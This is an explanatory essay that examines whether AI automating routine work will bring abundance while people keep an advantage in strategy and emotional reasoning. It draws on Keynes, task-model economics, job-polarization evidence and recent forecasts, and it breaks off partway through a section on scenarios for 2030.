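# Abundance through the automation of routine work, and whether people keep an advantage in strategy and emotional reasoning

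## The abundance scenario and its five premises

The abundance scenario is a hopeful picture of an economy in which advanced artificial intelligence takes over routine work, meaning work that follows rules someone can write down in advance, such as sorting invoices or counting stock. Food, housing and medicine become plentiful as a result. People move to work whose goal or standard of success is hard to write down, and they earn a good living from the two most important kinds, strategy and emotional reasoning. Strategy means choosing goals and committing resources when the outcome is uncertain and feedback is slow. Emotional reasoning means recognizing, understanding and responding to what other people feel.

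The abundance scenario combines ideas from an economist of the 1930s, a series of expert workshops and the heads of today's AI companies, and these ideas are not always consistent with one another.

### Origins

The scenario's prediction of plenty is nearly a century old. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written early in the Great Depression, the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that the standard of living in advanced countries would rise between fourfold and eightfold in a hundred years. That requires income to grow by only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. Keynes also thought that farming, mining and manufacturing might soon need only a quarter of the human effort they then took. He expected temporary "technological unemployment", because people would find ways to save labor faster than they found new uses for it.

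Keynes expected people to move into leisure, not into care or strategy. He dreaded this a little because he doubted that people trained to strive would know how to enjoy themselves, so he proposed sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. His prediction rested on a distinction between absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbors have, and relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying them lifts them above their neighbors. Absolute needs can be fully met. Keynes conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, which leaves room for an endless demand for work, but he gave this point little weight.

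*Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) lists higher output and shorter hours as separate forecasts. *Labor's Paradise Lost*, a 2012 Project Syndicate commentary, says that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, does not expect AI to bring the leisure once promised. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to...*, quotes his view that people will be "much busier" than they expected.

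The idea that people would turn to personal services appears in a project that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the executive Charles-Edouard Bouée launched at the World Economic Forum in April 2020. It brought together more than 150 experts, including science-fiction writers, and the organizers followed the workshops with interviews of 14 leading economists, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021) describes a split among the participants. One camp imagined a future much like Keynes's, in which people would explore and volunteer instead of holding jobs, and live on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The other camp regarded such a payment as an admission of failure and imagined people selling services that only people can provide, or that buyers prefer to get from people,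 such as therapy, tutoring, life coaching and community-building.

That second view is close to the abundance scenario, but the participants were asking what people would do if machines outperformed them at essentially every task, which is a much stronger assumption than the automation of routine work. Russell and Susskind also said that people would have to become "much better at being human" for such jobs to create real value, and they considered education and research notoriously weak in that area. The workshops imagined desirable futures, so they offer little evidence about which future is likely.

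Altman makes the case for a lasting human role in both care and strategy. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he writes that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that people will keep a long-term advantage over AI because they care about other people and not very much about machines. In *Three Observations*, he argues that "correctly deciding what to do" will have huge value. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes expanding jobs in care, education and community services as durable sectors of employment. Altman's predictions show that the scenario has influential believers, but his company sells the technology in question and he offers no model or data to support them.

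### The argument in five steps

Set out as an argument, the scenario needs five premises.

1. Machines take over routine work, and output per person rises.
2. The gain reaches food, housing and medicine.
3. People keep a comparative advantage in strategy and emotional reasoning. In other words, they give up less of other output by doing this work than machines would, even if the machines do it better.
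4. Demand for that work is large.
5. The work pays enough to live well on.

Each premise can be true while the next is false. Offices and factories might double their output while a shortage of building land keeps rents where they were. Comparative advantage determines which work suits people best, but not how many hours of it anyone wants to buy. Making horseshoes may be the best use of a blacksmith's time even if the town buys only two a week. In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind argues that some tasks will probably remain for people even when machines are more productive at everything, but warns that this does not mean wages "will be large enough for them to make a living". Much writing about AI and work does not separate whether tasks will remain for people from whether those tasks will pay enough to live on.

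Demand could also fall short. The publisher Tim O'Reilly builds four scenarios around whether companies use AI to do the same things with fewer people or to do things nobody could do before. In his account, jobs disappear in the first case because demand doesn't absorb the extra productivity. One reason he gives for optimism is what the economist Alex Imas calls the relational sector, the goods and services that buyers value partly because a person provides them.

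Strong demand alone does not ensure good pay, because pay also depends on how many people want the job. In the most prosperous 2030 scenario in the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), world growth approaches ten percent a year and many displaced workers find new occupations. Yet wages in care and hospitality slowly erode as more people compete for those jobs. The scenario is meant to help companies plan and does not estimate how large the effect would be, but the mechanism is ordinary supply and demand.

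Two of the premises are also connected, because people could live well on a modest wage if food, housing and medicine became very cheap, but would need to earn much more otherwise. Even if human work stopped paying, people in a rich economy could still live well if governments shared out the gains through a basic income or a public fund, as the workshops' leisure camp hoped. The last three premises would then no longer matter to their standard of living.

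### Three meanings of abundance

Writers on AI use "abundance" to mean more goods, lower prices, or access for everyone, but these don't always come together. Suppose a country's only licensed factory makes 10 million doses of a drug a year and sells them at $50 each. If new machines double its output and the company exports the additional doses, patients at home still pay $50. Some years later the patent expires and competitors push the price down to $5, but a patient who has no income, or who lives a day's journey from a pharmacy, still goes without the drug. If 10 million doses were enough for every patient, a public health service could have provided access before the factory installed new machines, by buying all the doses and giving them away.

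Elon Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that by 2036 AI and robots will produce so many goods and services that money will not matter and falling prices will be the main economic problem (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). The investor Vinod Khosla replied that this would happen "only if the politics permits this great abundance". He treats the technology that creates plenty and the political will to share it as separate problems.

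Altman more often talks about prices. He expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of the electricity that AI runs on, and Fortune (2026) quotes him on a "forever deflationary world" in which GDP, the total value of what an economy produces, might plummet. If prices fall fast enough, the dollar value of output can shrink even while people consume more. The policy list from his company, OpenAI, also proposes affordable AI for all and a national investment fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth.

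Business leaders did not expect the benefits of AI to arrive together. In a 2024 survey of more than 10,000 executives, cited by the World Economic Forum, 37 percent expected AI to make goods and services more accessible and 30 percent expected it to make them more affordable. About 45 percent expected higher profit margins, and 12 percent expected higher wages. The survey predates the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, so it is weak evidence of what will happen. It does suggest that the people who set prices and wages expected owners to benefit before staff.

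### Some economic vocabulary

Economists have standard terms for the links between these premises, and a small bakery is enough to explain most of them.

A *task* is a single type of work, and a *job* is a set of tasks. A baker's job includes weighing flour, deciding how many loaves to bake before a holiday, and calming a customer whose wedding cake has collapsed. Machines usually take over tasks rather than whole jobs, so a machine that weighs flour perfectly may leave the baker employed.

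Two things are *complements* if each is worth more when the other is plentiful, as flour and yeast are. They are *substitutes* if one can take the other's place, as butter and margarine can. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how much buyers change the proportions of two goods they use when the relative price changes. If butter becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to margarine and a baker cuts the ratio of butter to margarine by a quarter, the elasticity is about 3. If yeast becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to flour, the baker can hardly use less of it, so the ratio of yeast to flour drops by perhaps 2 percent and the elasticity is about 0.2.

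The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of 1. Below 1, the input that has become relatively more expensive takes a larger share of the budget, so the baker now spends about 8 percent more on yeast relative to flour. Above 1, it takes a smaller share, and spending on butter relative to margarine falls by about 17 percent. In the same way, cheap machines shift spending toward people if machine and human work are complements, and away from people if they are substitutes.

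A *bottleneck*, in the ordinary sense, is the part of a process that limits the output of the whole. If a bakery's only oven can bake 100 loaves an hour, a faster mixer won't raise output above that until the owner buys a second oven.

The *real wage* is pay measured by what it buys. An assistant who earns $20 an hour when a loaf of bread costs $4 can buy five loaves with an hour's pay. If pay drops to $18 and the price of a loaf to $3, an hour's pay buys six. Measured in bread, the real wage has risen by a fifth even though pay has fallen. A proper measure covers everything the assistant buys, including rent, so cheaper bread alone doesn't show that the real wage has risen.

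The *labor share* is the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital and land. Suppose a bakery has $1,000 a day left after paying its suppliers, of which the staff get $600 and the owner and landlord get $400. The labor share is 60 percent. If new machines raise the total to $2,000 and the staff get $700, they are better off, but their share has dropped to 35 percent. The abundance scenario can still hold when the labor share falls, provided the real wage is high enough.

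Finally, *compute* means the computing resources that run AI systems, chiefly chips and the electricity they use. When the baker asks a chatbot to draft the week's flour order, the chatbot uses a little compute. Altman put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a little over one second. But a chip working on the flour order cannot draft a legal contract at the same moment, so even when compute is cheap, using it for one task means giving up other work it could have done.

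### Two rival pictures

People who doubt the scenario tend to doubt it from opposite directions. Some expect a smaller and slower gain in output. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) defends the view that AI is a "normal technology" unless some future break occurs, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Even then, he argues, no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he does expect jobs to become radically different. On this view, machines spread through the economy gradually, people do much of their work alongside them, and there may be no moment at which basic goods become plentiful.

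Others accept that output will grow enormously but expect machines to replace nearly all human work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has publicly moved toward this view. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he expected comparative advantage to keep people economically relevant in the short term, but not in the long run, once AI became broadly effective and very cheap. By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he was betting "pretty strongly" against a smooth adjustment, while suggesting that the economy might grow by 10 to 20 percent a year. It would double in about seven years at the lower rate and about four at the higher.

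Amodei's main reason is that earlier machines left people other kinds of work to move into. Farm workers moved to factories, and later generations moved to offices. AI covers so wide a range of mental abilities, he argues, that it will also be good at the new jobs that would normally replace the old ones. He doesn't expect the remaining gaps in its abilities to last either, because companies look for each model's weaknesses and train the next one to remove them, often within months. He is less certain about work that needs a human touch. He grants that some such work exists but doubts there is enough to employ nearly everyone.

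## Routine work, and work that is hard to specify or check

The abundance scenario depends on a division between work that machines take over and work that stays with people, and Amodei doubts that any such division will last long. For decades, economists separated tasks whose rules a programmer could write down from tasks whose rules nobody could state. That distinction explained much of how computers changed jobs in the late twentieth century, and it is a large part of why strategy and care came to seem safe from automation.

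### Rules that a programmer can write

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task routine if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules, as they can when monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. A task is non-routine if nobody understands its rules well enough to put them into computer code. The distinction doesn't depend on how dull or frequent the task is. Driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a check were non-routine in 2003, although most adults find them easy.

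The three economists also separated cognitive tasks, which process information, from manual ones. That gave four groups, each with its own prediction.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace workers. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others. Computers make workers more productive. |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace workers. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect either way. |

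Strategic work and the listening and talking involved in care are non-routine cognitive tasks. Lifting or bathing a patient is a non-routine manual task.

The predictions come from a small model in which output depends on routine and non-routine work together. Computers can replace workers perfectly in routine tasks but not at all in non-routine ones. In the simplest case, output is the square root of (*R* + *C*) × *N*, where *R* is people's routine work, *C* is the computers' routine work and *N* is non-routine work. If the price of computing halves, pay for routine work halves too, because no employer will pay a person more for routine output than a computer costs. Firms buy computing until they have four times as much routine input for each unit of non-routine work, and pay for non-routine work doubles. Some people who used to earn more from routine tasks now switch to non-routine ones.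 Workers' gains in this model depend on the assumption that computers can do none of the non-routine work.

To test the model, Autor and colleagues needed to know what people did at work, not only their job titles. The US Department of Labor had sent examiners into workplaces to score more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics. The economists used five of these scores to represent the types of task. For example, the score for directing, controlling and planning activities represented non-routine work with other people. They matched the scores to census and survey data for 1960 to 1998 and ranked each job against the jobs of 1960, on a scale from 0 to 100.

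Between 1970 and 1998, the average rank for routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 points and for routine manual work by 4.3. It rose by 6.8 points for non-routine analytic work and by 11.5 for non-routine work with other people. The changes were largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest. In the 1960s, before computers had spread, routine work was still growing, and the industries that would later computerize did not differ significantly from the rest.

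Tasks also changed within jobs that kept their names. In 1976 the government's career handbook described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000 it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet.

The measurements are crude. The economists used finger dexterity to measure all routine manual work, and when they replaced their scores with broader composites, the link between computers and routine cognitive work was significant only in the 1990s. The result is also only a correlation, because computers were not assigned to industries at random. But there was no link in the 1960s, which makes it hard to explain the later one by trends already under way.

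Routine tasks were concentrated in middle-wage jobs such as bookkeeping, clerical work and factory production. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, reported that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 percent of US employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. Jobs grew at both ends of the pay scale, among managers and professionals and among cleaners, cooks and personal carers. In 16 European Union countries, the middle-wage share of employment fell by 4.9 to 14.9 percentage points from 1993 to 2010. Economists call this job polarization.

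Computers were probably not the only cause of polarization. Autor also lists trade, offshoring and weaker unions, and cites two studies that classified jobs differently and found no polarization in the United States. Lynch, in a commentary on Autor's paper that shares its title, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, called the argument compelling but thought it less clear how polarization would affect future wages.

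This history partly supports the abundance scenario, because machines took over a great deal of routine work and people found other jobs. But the scenario also assumes that people move to better work, and many workers without a college degree moved into service jobs that mostly paid less than the old office and factory jobs.

### Why strategy and care looked safe

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". A good driver can't teach someone to drive just by explaining it, and a theory of how cars work doesn't help. Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why some tasks had not been automated. Programmers can only write procedures that someone understands explicitly. People crack an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognize a bird from a glimpse or write a persuasive paragraph without knowing how they do it, so no one could program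 a computer to do the same.

Roboticists had noticed something similar in the 1980s. Hans Moravec pointed out that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers or pass an intelligence test like an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec's paradox is that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and the reverse.

Autor thinks Polanyi's observation explains Moravec's. People invented logic and arithmetic as formal tools, so the rules are already written down. Walking, seeing, common sense and spoken language evolved, so anyone who wants to program them has to work out the rules from behavior.

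Together the two paradoxes appeared to protect jobs at both ends of the pay scale. An executive judging a rival and a nurse sensing that a patient is frightened both rely on knowledge they cannot fully put into words. Moravec's paradox also applies to the nurse's manual work.

In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, the economist David Deming found that the share of US jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by 11.8 percentage points between 1980 and 2012, and that wages in those jobs also grew faster. The share of jobs requiring a lot of mathematics but little social interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Social skills also predicted wages and full-time work much better for people aged 25 to 33 who had started work in the mid-2000s than for people of the same age who had started in the mid-1980s.

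Deming explains this with a model of teamwork. Colleagues are good at different things and gain by swapping tasks, but swapping takes coordination, and people with social skills coordinate more easily. He uses "social skills" to mean the ability to work with others, which overlaps only partly with comforting or caring for them. He also suggests that technology might have favored social jobs partly because reading other people relies on tacit knowledge and had "at least so far" been difficult to automate. Trade, offshoring and the growth of services also explain part of the trend. His data end in 2012, before computers could hold a conversation, so they can't show whether people will still earn more for social skills once computers can.

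### Learning from examples

Polanyi's paradox limits machines only if someone has to write the rules, and machine learning removes that step. To build a system that reads checks, an engineer collects scanned checks and the amounts that people typed in for them. A program with many adjustable numbers guesses each amount, and a training procedure changes those numbers slightly to reduce the errors. After enough rounds, the program can read handwriting that was not in the training data, even though no one has written rules for recognizing each digit.

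Large language models learn from text in the same way. A model predicts the next fragment of a document, the training procedure corrects it, and this repeats over an enormous body of writing. Because that writing includes legal arguments, business plans, diagnoses and letters of condolence, the model picks up patterns in how people produce them, including patterns the writers could not have described.

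Economists anticipated this but underestimated it. In 2003 Autor and colleagues noted that pattern-recognition software was under development and had played little part in the computer revolution. They quoted the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who said in 1999 that idioms and metaphors derailed the language programs of the day. In 2014 Autor described machines that learn from human examples as computer science's attempt to get around Polanyi's paradox, but he still called the obstacles to replacing people's judgment and common sense "immense".

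Legal writing is still non-routine by the 2003 definition, because nobody has written down its rules, yet machines now do a good deal of it. In 2003, the tasks whose rules people could not state were nearly the same as the tasks machines could not do. That is no longer true, so being non-routine is now weak evidence that a task is safe from automation.

### A proof that a computer can check

Finding a proof of a hard theorem is about as far from routine as work can be. Mathematicians can teach methods that have worked before, but nobody can write down steps that will lead to a new proof in a reasonable time.

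Checking a finished proof can be entirely routine. If the author writes it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, no one has to read it closely, however long it is. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem, but that is usually quick compared with checking the argument.

Exact checking helps automation in two ways. During training, a system can attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that pass, so it doesn't depend on examples of people doing the work. After training, a buyer can use a result without trusting whoever produced it. Medical diagnosis has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so a patient diagnosed by a machine has to trust the machine or pay someone to check the diagnosis.

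### Three separate properties

Non-routine work and hard-to-specify work are different, as mathematical proof shows, though the scenario tends to treat them as the same. A task is routine if someone can write down the steps for doing it. It is hard to specify if it is difficult to write down what would count as success. It is hard to check if it takes a lot of time or money to find out whether the finished work is any good.

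| Task | Can someone write down the steps? | Can someone write down the goal? | Can someone check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Mostly | Yes | Easily. The accounts must balance and match the bank's records. |
| Proving a theorem | No | Yes, exactly | Exactly, if the proof is in a language like Lean. |
| Cleaning a hotel room | No | Mostly | In a minute, by looking. |
| Designing a logo | No | No | Quickly. The client can tell on sight whether she likes it. |
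| Choosing which market a company enters | No | Partly. Profit, but over how many years and at what risk? | Slowly and never fully. Nobody sees what the other market would have brought. |
| Comforting a bereaved person | No | No | Poorly. Grief eases for many reasons, and politeness hides failure. |

The column on steps separates bookkeeping from the other five tasks. This division was a fair guide to what computers could do in 1990, but today it groups theorem-proving, which AI does extremely well, with hotel cleaning, which AI barely does.

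Whether someone can write down the goal is a slightly better guide to which work can be automated, because it separates the proof from the condolence visit. But it fails for logos, because few clients can describe the logo they want, yet image generators produce usable designs in seconds and the client picks one.

The idea that machines take over work that is easy to check fits best for work done on a screen. Machines already do bookkeeping, proofs and logos, all of which are easy to check. Software fits too, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a reason to expect this pattern. Developers steer their systems with benchmarks, standard tests with clear numerical scores, and mostly compare a machine working alone with a person working alone. Skills such as asking a clarifying question or adapting to what a colleague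 knows rarely earn points. The paper argues for changing the tests but does not measure how much they distort progress. If the paper is right, some of the remaining human advantage in dealing with people reflects what developers chose to score, which they could change.

Hotel cleaning is an exception, since a supervisor can inspect a room in a minute but machines still can't clean it. Moravec's paradox has held up better than Polanyi's, partly because physical tasks are harder for machines to practice. Each failed attempt at making a bed takes time in a real room and may break a lamp, whereas failing at a proof uses only a little computing.

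Difficulty in checking work also protects people from automation less than it seems to. A language model can write a market-entry plan or a letter of condolence by imitation, even if no one can score the result. The buyer has no proof that the plan is good, but the same is true of a plan from a human consultant. A company that cannot tell good strategy from bad might stay with people it trusts, or it might buy the cheaper AI plan. Researchers have begun to test AI directly on business decisions and on replies to people in distress, which gives better evidence than sorting six tasks into categories.

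### Work that trains its replacement

Machines that learn from examples get most of them from people doing their jobs. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models this mathematically as an economy of many tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines. Firms use whichever is cheaper. Every time a task is done, it produces data that make machines better at that task, though each additional batch helps less than the one before. Labor therefore, in the economists' phrase, "trains its own replacement", as when a call center's transcripts help to train the system that later answers the calls.

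How far automation goes depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks and on η (eta), which measures how strongly more data raise a machine's productivity. If the elasticity is no greater than 1/η, machines eventually do almost everything. For example, if η is 0.5, the threshold is an elasticity of 2.

When tasks are complements, the economy needs some of each, so people must keep doing the tasks that machines are bad at, and that work produces the data machines lack. When tasks are easy to substitute, spending shifts toward the tasks machines already do well. As the other tasks shrink, they generate little new data, and some of them may stay with people permanently.

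In this model, if the abilities of machines are fixed, complementarity between tasks raises wages, because cheap machine output makes the remaining human work more valuable. If that human work also trains the machines, complementarity leads to full automation, and wages rise for a while and then stagnate. Wages grow without limit only when tasks are easy enough to substitute for one another that automation stays partial. The abundance scenario depends on human work complementing machine work, but here that complementarity gradually erodes the human advantage.

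The same model predicts that automation slows down. If the stock of machines is fixed, the share of tasks that people do declines as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. Suppose people do 40 percent of tasks after 5 years and their share halves whenever the elapsed time doubles. They do 20 percent after 10 years, 10 percent after 20 and 5 percent after 40. If the share halved every five years instead, it would reach 5 percent after 20 years. People keep the last tasks even though machines could do them, because computing is scarce and firms earn more by using it elsewhere.

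That long tail benefits workers only under certain conditions. Farboodi and colleagues derive it by holding the amount of capital constant, but companies are building computing capacity quickly. When people in the model can save and invest in more machines, output grows explosively while wages still stagnate in the long run. Data from one task can also improve performance on another, as when practice at drafting contracts helps a system draft insurance policies. If a chain of such links connects every task to every other, full automation follows however complementary the tasks are.

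The model barely covers strategy and care, but its logic suggests that they would be automated late. It assumes that all work leaves usable data, as processing an invoice does. But a conversation between a hospice nurse and a widow leaves none unless somebody records it, and a company may choose a new market only once in ten years, which gives few examples to learn from. In one version of the model, a core of data-rich industries automates quickly and uses most of its data within the core, while people still do most of the work everywhere else. Programming and office work might be such a core.

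### Rating where people keep an advantage

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, try to measure people's advantage over AI task by task. They built their scores to study employment, but the scores also estimate which work AI can do. They had a language model split 19,281 task descriptions from a US government database of occupations into 99,157 smaller pieces. Three language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rated every piece at four stages of AI: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) and agents (which carry out long tasks with software tools). The models judged how much time AI could save, whether it could finish the piece alone to a professional standard, and whether a person kept an advantage.

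Preparing a tax return, for example, has six pieces. At the chatbot stage, one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated people as having the advantage in pieces that take up 80 percent of the time. With reasoning models, that share fell to 20 percent, leaving only talking to the client and authorizing the return. AI could finish none of the pieces alone until the agent stage, when it could finish all except those two.

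Across all occupations, a combined score from 0 to 100 rose from about 12 before chatbots to 45 with agents. The human advantage shrank most with chatbots and reasoning models, and AI's ability to finish work alone grew most with agents. The score rose most for computer programmers, by 65 points, followed closely by proofreaders, technical writers and database administrators. It rose by about 9 points for dishwashers and roofers. Moravec's paradox would have been a better guide to safe careers than the 2003 categories, which would have favored programming and technical writing because both involve a lot of non-routine cognitive work.

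These ratings are weakest on strategy and emotional reasoning, the areas where the abundance scenario relies on them. The instructions that Dominski and colleagues gave the models state that AI agents "cannot build trust, empathy, or interpersonal rapport" and list therapy and setting strategy in a crisis as examples of human advantage. A model that rates people as better at comforting or strategy is partly repeating its instructions, so the ratings offer almost no independent evidence that people are better at either.

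The three models rated largely the same tasks as more exposed, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, but they all had the same instructions. Their average scores differed more. With agents, the average task score was 47 from Anthropic's model and 41 from OpenAI's. A fourth model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averaged 27, but the economists did not include it in the final score. When Anthropic's model rated whole tasks instead of pieces, its average dropped from 47 to 33.

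In one outside check across 141 occupations, the rise in the combined score correlated at 0.71 with the share of workers who say they use generative AI in their jobs. This supports the ranking of occupations, but it doesn't separately test the rating of human advantage.

The ratings also use "comparative advantage" in a looser sense than economists do. The models rated people as having it if a person does the work more effectively, if law or custom requires a person, or if the work loses its value when a machine does it. The first criterion is absolute advantage, and none of the three accounts for what else the person or the computer could do with the time. A tax preparer could therefore be rated as having no advantage in any part of the job and still have a comparative advantage in some of it.

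## How automating part of the work raises output and wages

The abundance scenario depends on people gaining when machines take over some of their tasks, whichever tasks those are. Economists usually study this with the task model, which treats an economy's output as the combined result of many tasks. When machines take over half the work in this model, pay rises fourfold under some assumptions and falls under others.

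### Cheaper machines and weak links

Suppose making and selling a loaf of bread takes ten tasks, from weighing flour to serving customers. For each task, the bakery can employ a person or rent a machine, and it picks whichever costs less for the same result. A worker who earns $20 an hour and weighs 100 portions an hour costs 20 cents per portion. A machine that rents for $30 an hour is cheaper only if it weighs more than 150 portions an hour. The bakery automates a task when machines improve enough, or wages rise enough, to make the machine cheaper.

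So a person and a machine are substitutes within a task, but different tasks are complements, because weighing the flour perfectly can't make up for not baking the dough. This means the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), is below 1.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links". Even if machines did every task but one in infinite quantity, total output would be no larger than the output of that last task. They set σ at 0.3. Nobody can observe σ directly, but studies of how easily firms swap labor for capital mostly find elasticities below 1, and the average is 0.3 in a review they cite. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than the one between capital and labor, because firms also swap labor for capital by automating more tasks.

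The history of computers also suggests that computing can't easily stand in for other tasks. If it could, spending should have shifted toward it as it became cheap. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0 percent. However, some studies of occupations find elasticities of substitution above 1.

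### Pay when the machines are free

Start with an economy in which people do everything and each task costs the same per unit. Machines then take over tasks that made up a share *s* of costs. If *w* is the cost of a task that people still do and *c* the cost of one that machines do, the price of a loaf is

P = [(1 − s) × w^(1−σ) + s × c^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

If the machines are free, *c* is zero and the second term disappears. The real wage, which is the wage divided by the price, then rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

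With σ at 0.5 and a fifth of the work automated, the factor is 0.8^(−2), or about 1.56. Workers no longer do a fifth of the tasks. Because those tasks are now free, the bakery does many more of them, perhaps testing every batch of dough instead of one in ten, so each loaf also needs 20 percent less of every remaining task. Together, these savings cut the labor in a loaf to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of what it was, and an hour's pay buys 1.56 times as much bread.

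| Share of work automated | σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 27 | 100 |

Most of the gain comes late in the process of automation. At σ = 0.5, automating a task that makes up 2 percent of costs raises pay by only 4 percent, however cheap the machine becomes. The formula also stops working when every task is automated, because it relies on there being some tasks that only people can do.

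Free machines are an extreme case. If machines instead do a fifth of the work for half of what the workers had cost, measured in bread, and σ is 0.5, the real wage rises by about 15 percent and workers' share of income falls from 100 to 86 percent. If the machines are only 10 percent cheaper, the wage rises by less than 3 percent and workers' share falls to 81 percent.

Economists call the loss of tasks to machines the *displacement effect* and the gain from cheaper production the *productivity effect*. Displacement is about as large whether a machine cuts costs a little or a lot, because the pay for the task moves to the machine's owner either way. The productivity effect depends on how much the machine saves. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the phrase "so-so automation" for machines that displace many workers and save very little.

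New tasks can also bring work back to people. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that new tasks appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones between 1947 and 1987, but only about half as fast from 1987 to 2017. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18 percent of US workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970, and that new work pays more because it requires scarce expertise.

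Jones and Tonetti are more cautious about new tasks. If tasks are complements, adding one can reduce output because it may be a weak link. They model inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, such as tilling a field by hand, then with an ox, and later with a satellite-guided tractor.

### Why growth may speed up slowly

Weak links also affect how soon automation makes an economy rich. Jones and Tonetti split past US growth into its sources and found that switching a task to a machine adds nothing at first, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of productivity growth after 1950 would not have happened if firms had automated no more tasks from then on.

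That number depends on a weak measurement. The economists asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they themselves call "heroic". The result still fits the pattern in the table, where automating more tasks matters more than doing the same tasks more cheaply.

Their forecasts vary widely. If AI continues the broad pattern since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income in the model becomes infinite in about 2060. Even then, this happens only when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

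Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. Historical evidence can't settle the disagreement, because it concerns how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks. If Jones is right, the abundance scenario's first premise would still hold, but people might wait decades for abundance.

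### When machines are scarce

In an economy where people do everything by hand, automation can't reduce the average wage, because firms could always go back to the old method. But real workers depend on ovens, vans and buildings, and AI can make those more expensive.

Suppose a loaf costs $1.00, with 40 cents going to equipment and buildings and 60 cents to wages. AI takes over a fifth of the workers' tasks, which cost 12 cents, and does them for 10.8 cents. But so many firms are investing at once that the cost of renting any kind of capital rises by 5 percent. The bakery now pays 53.3 cents for capital, including the AI, and 48 cents for wages, so the loaf costs a little over $1.01. If hourly pay stays the same in dollars, it buys 1.3 percent less bread. The bakery keeps the AI because it now costs 11.3 cents, which is still less than the 12 cents that people would cost.

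If the AI had done those tasks at half their old cost, the loaf would cost about 96 cents and wages would buy 4 percent more. So wages fall when the saving is small and capital is hard to expand.

In the long run firms can build more machines, and in standard theory workers then receive the whole productivity gain. Korinek and colleagues study the shorter period up to 2030, when firms can't add capital as easily. In their model, each 1 percent rise in the cost of renting capital lowers the wage by about two-thirds of a percent. They assume that a 1 percent rise in that cost increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. They chose this fairly high figure because investors all over the world finance data centers, and builders can finish one in a year or two.

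### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and their co-authors wrote the paper for Anthropic, which sells AI. They want to show which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and they attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They use a σ of 0.5. Their model divides US workers into two groups, and AI directly affects only the cognitive group. That group has 62 percent of workers and covers management, professional, sales and office jobs. The other group includes construction, repair, cleaning, cooking, transport and factory work.

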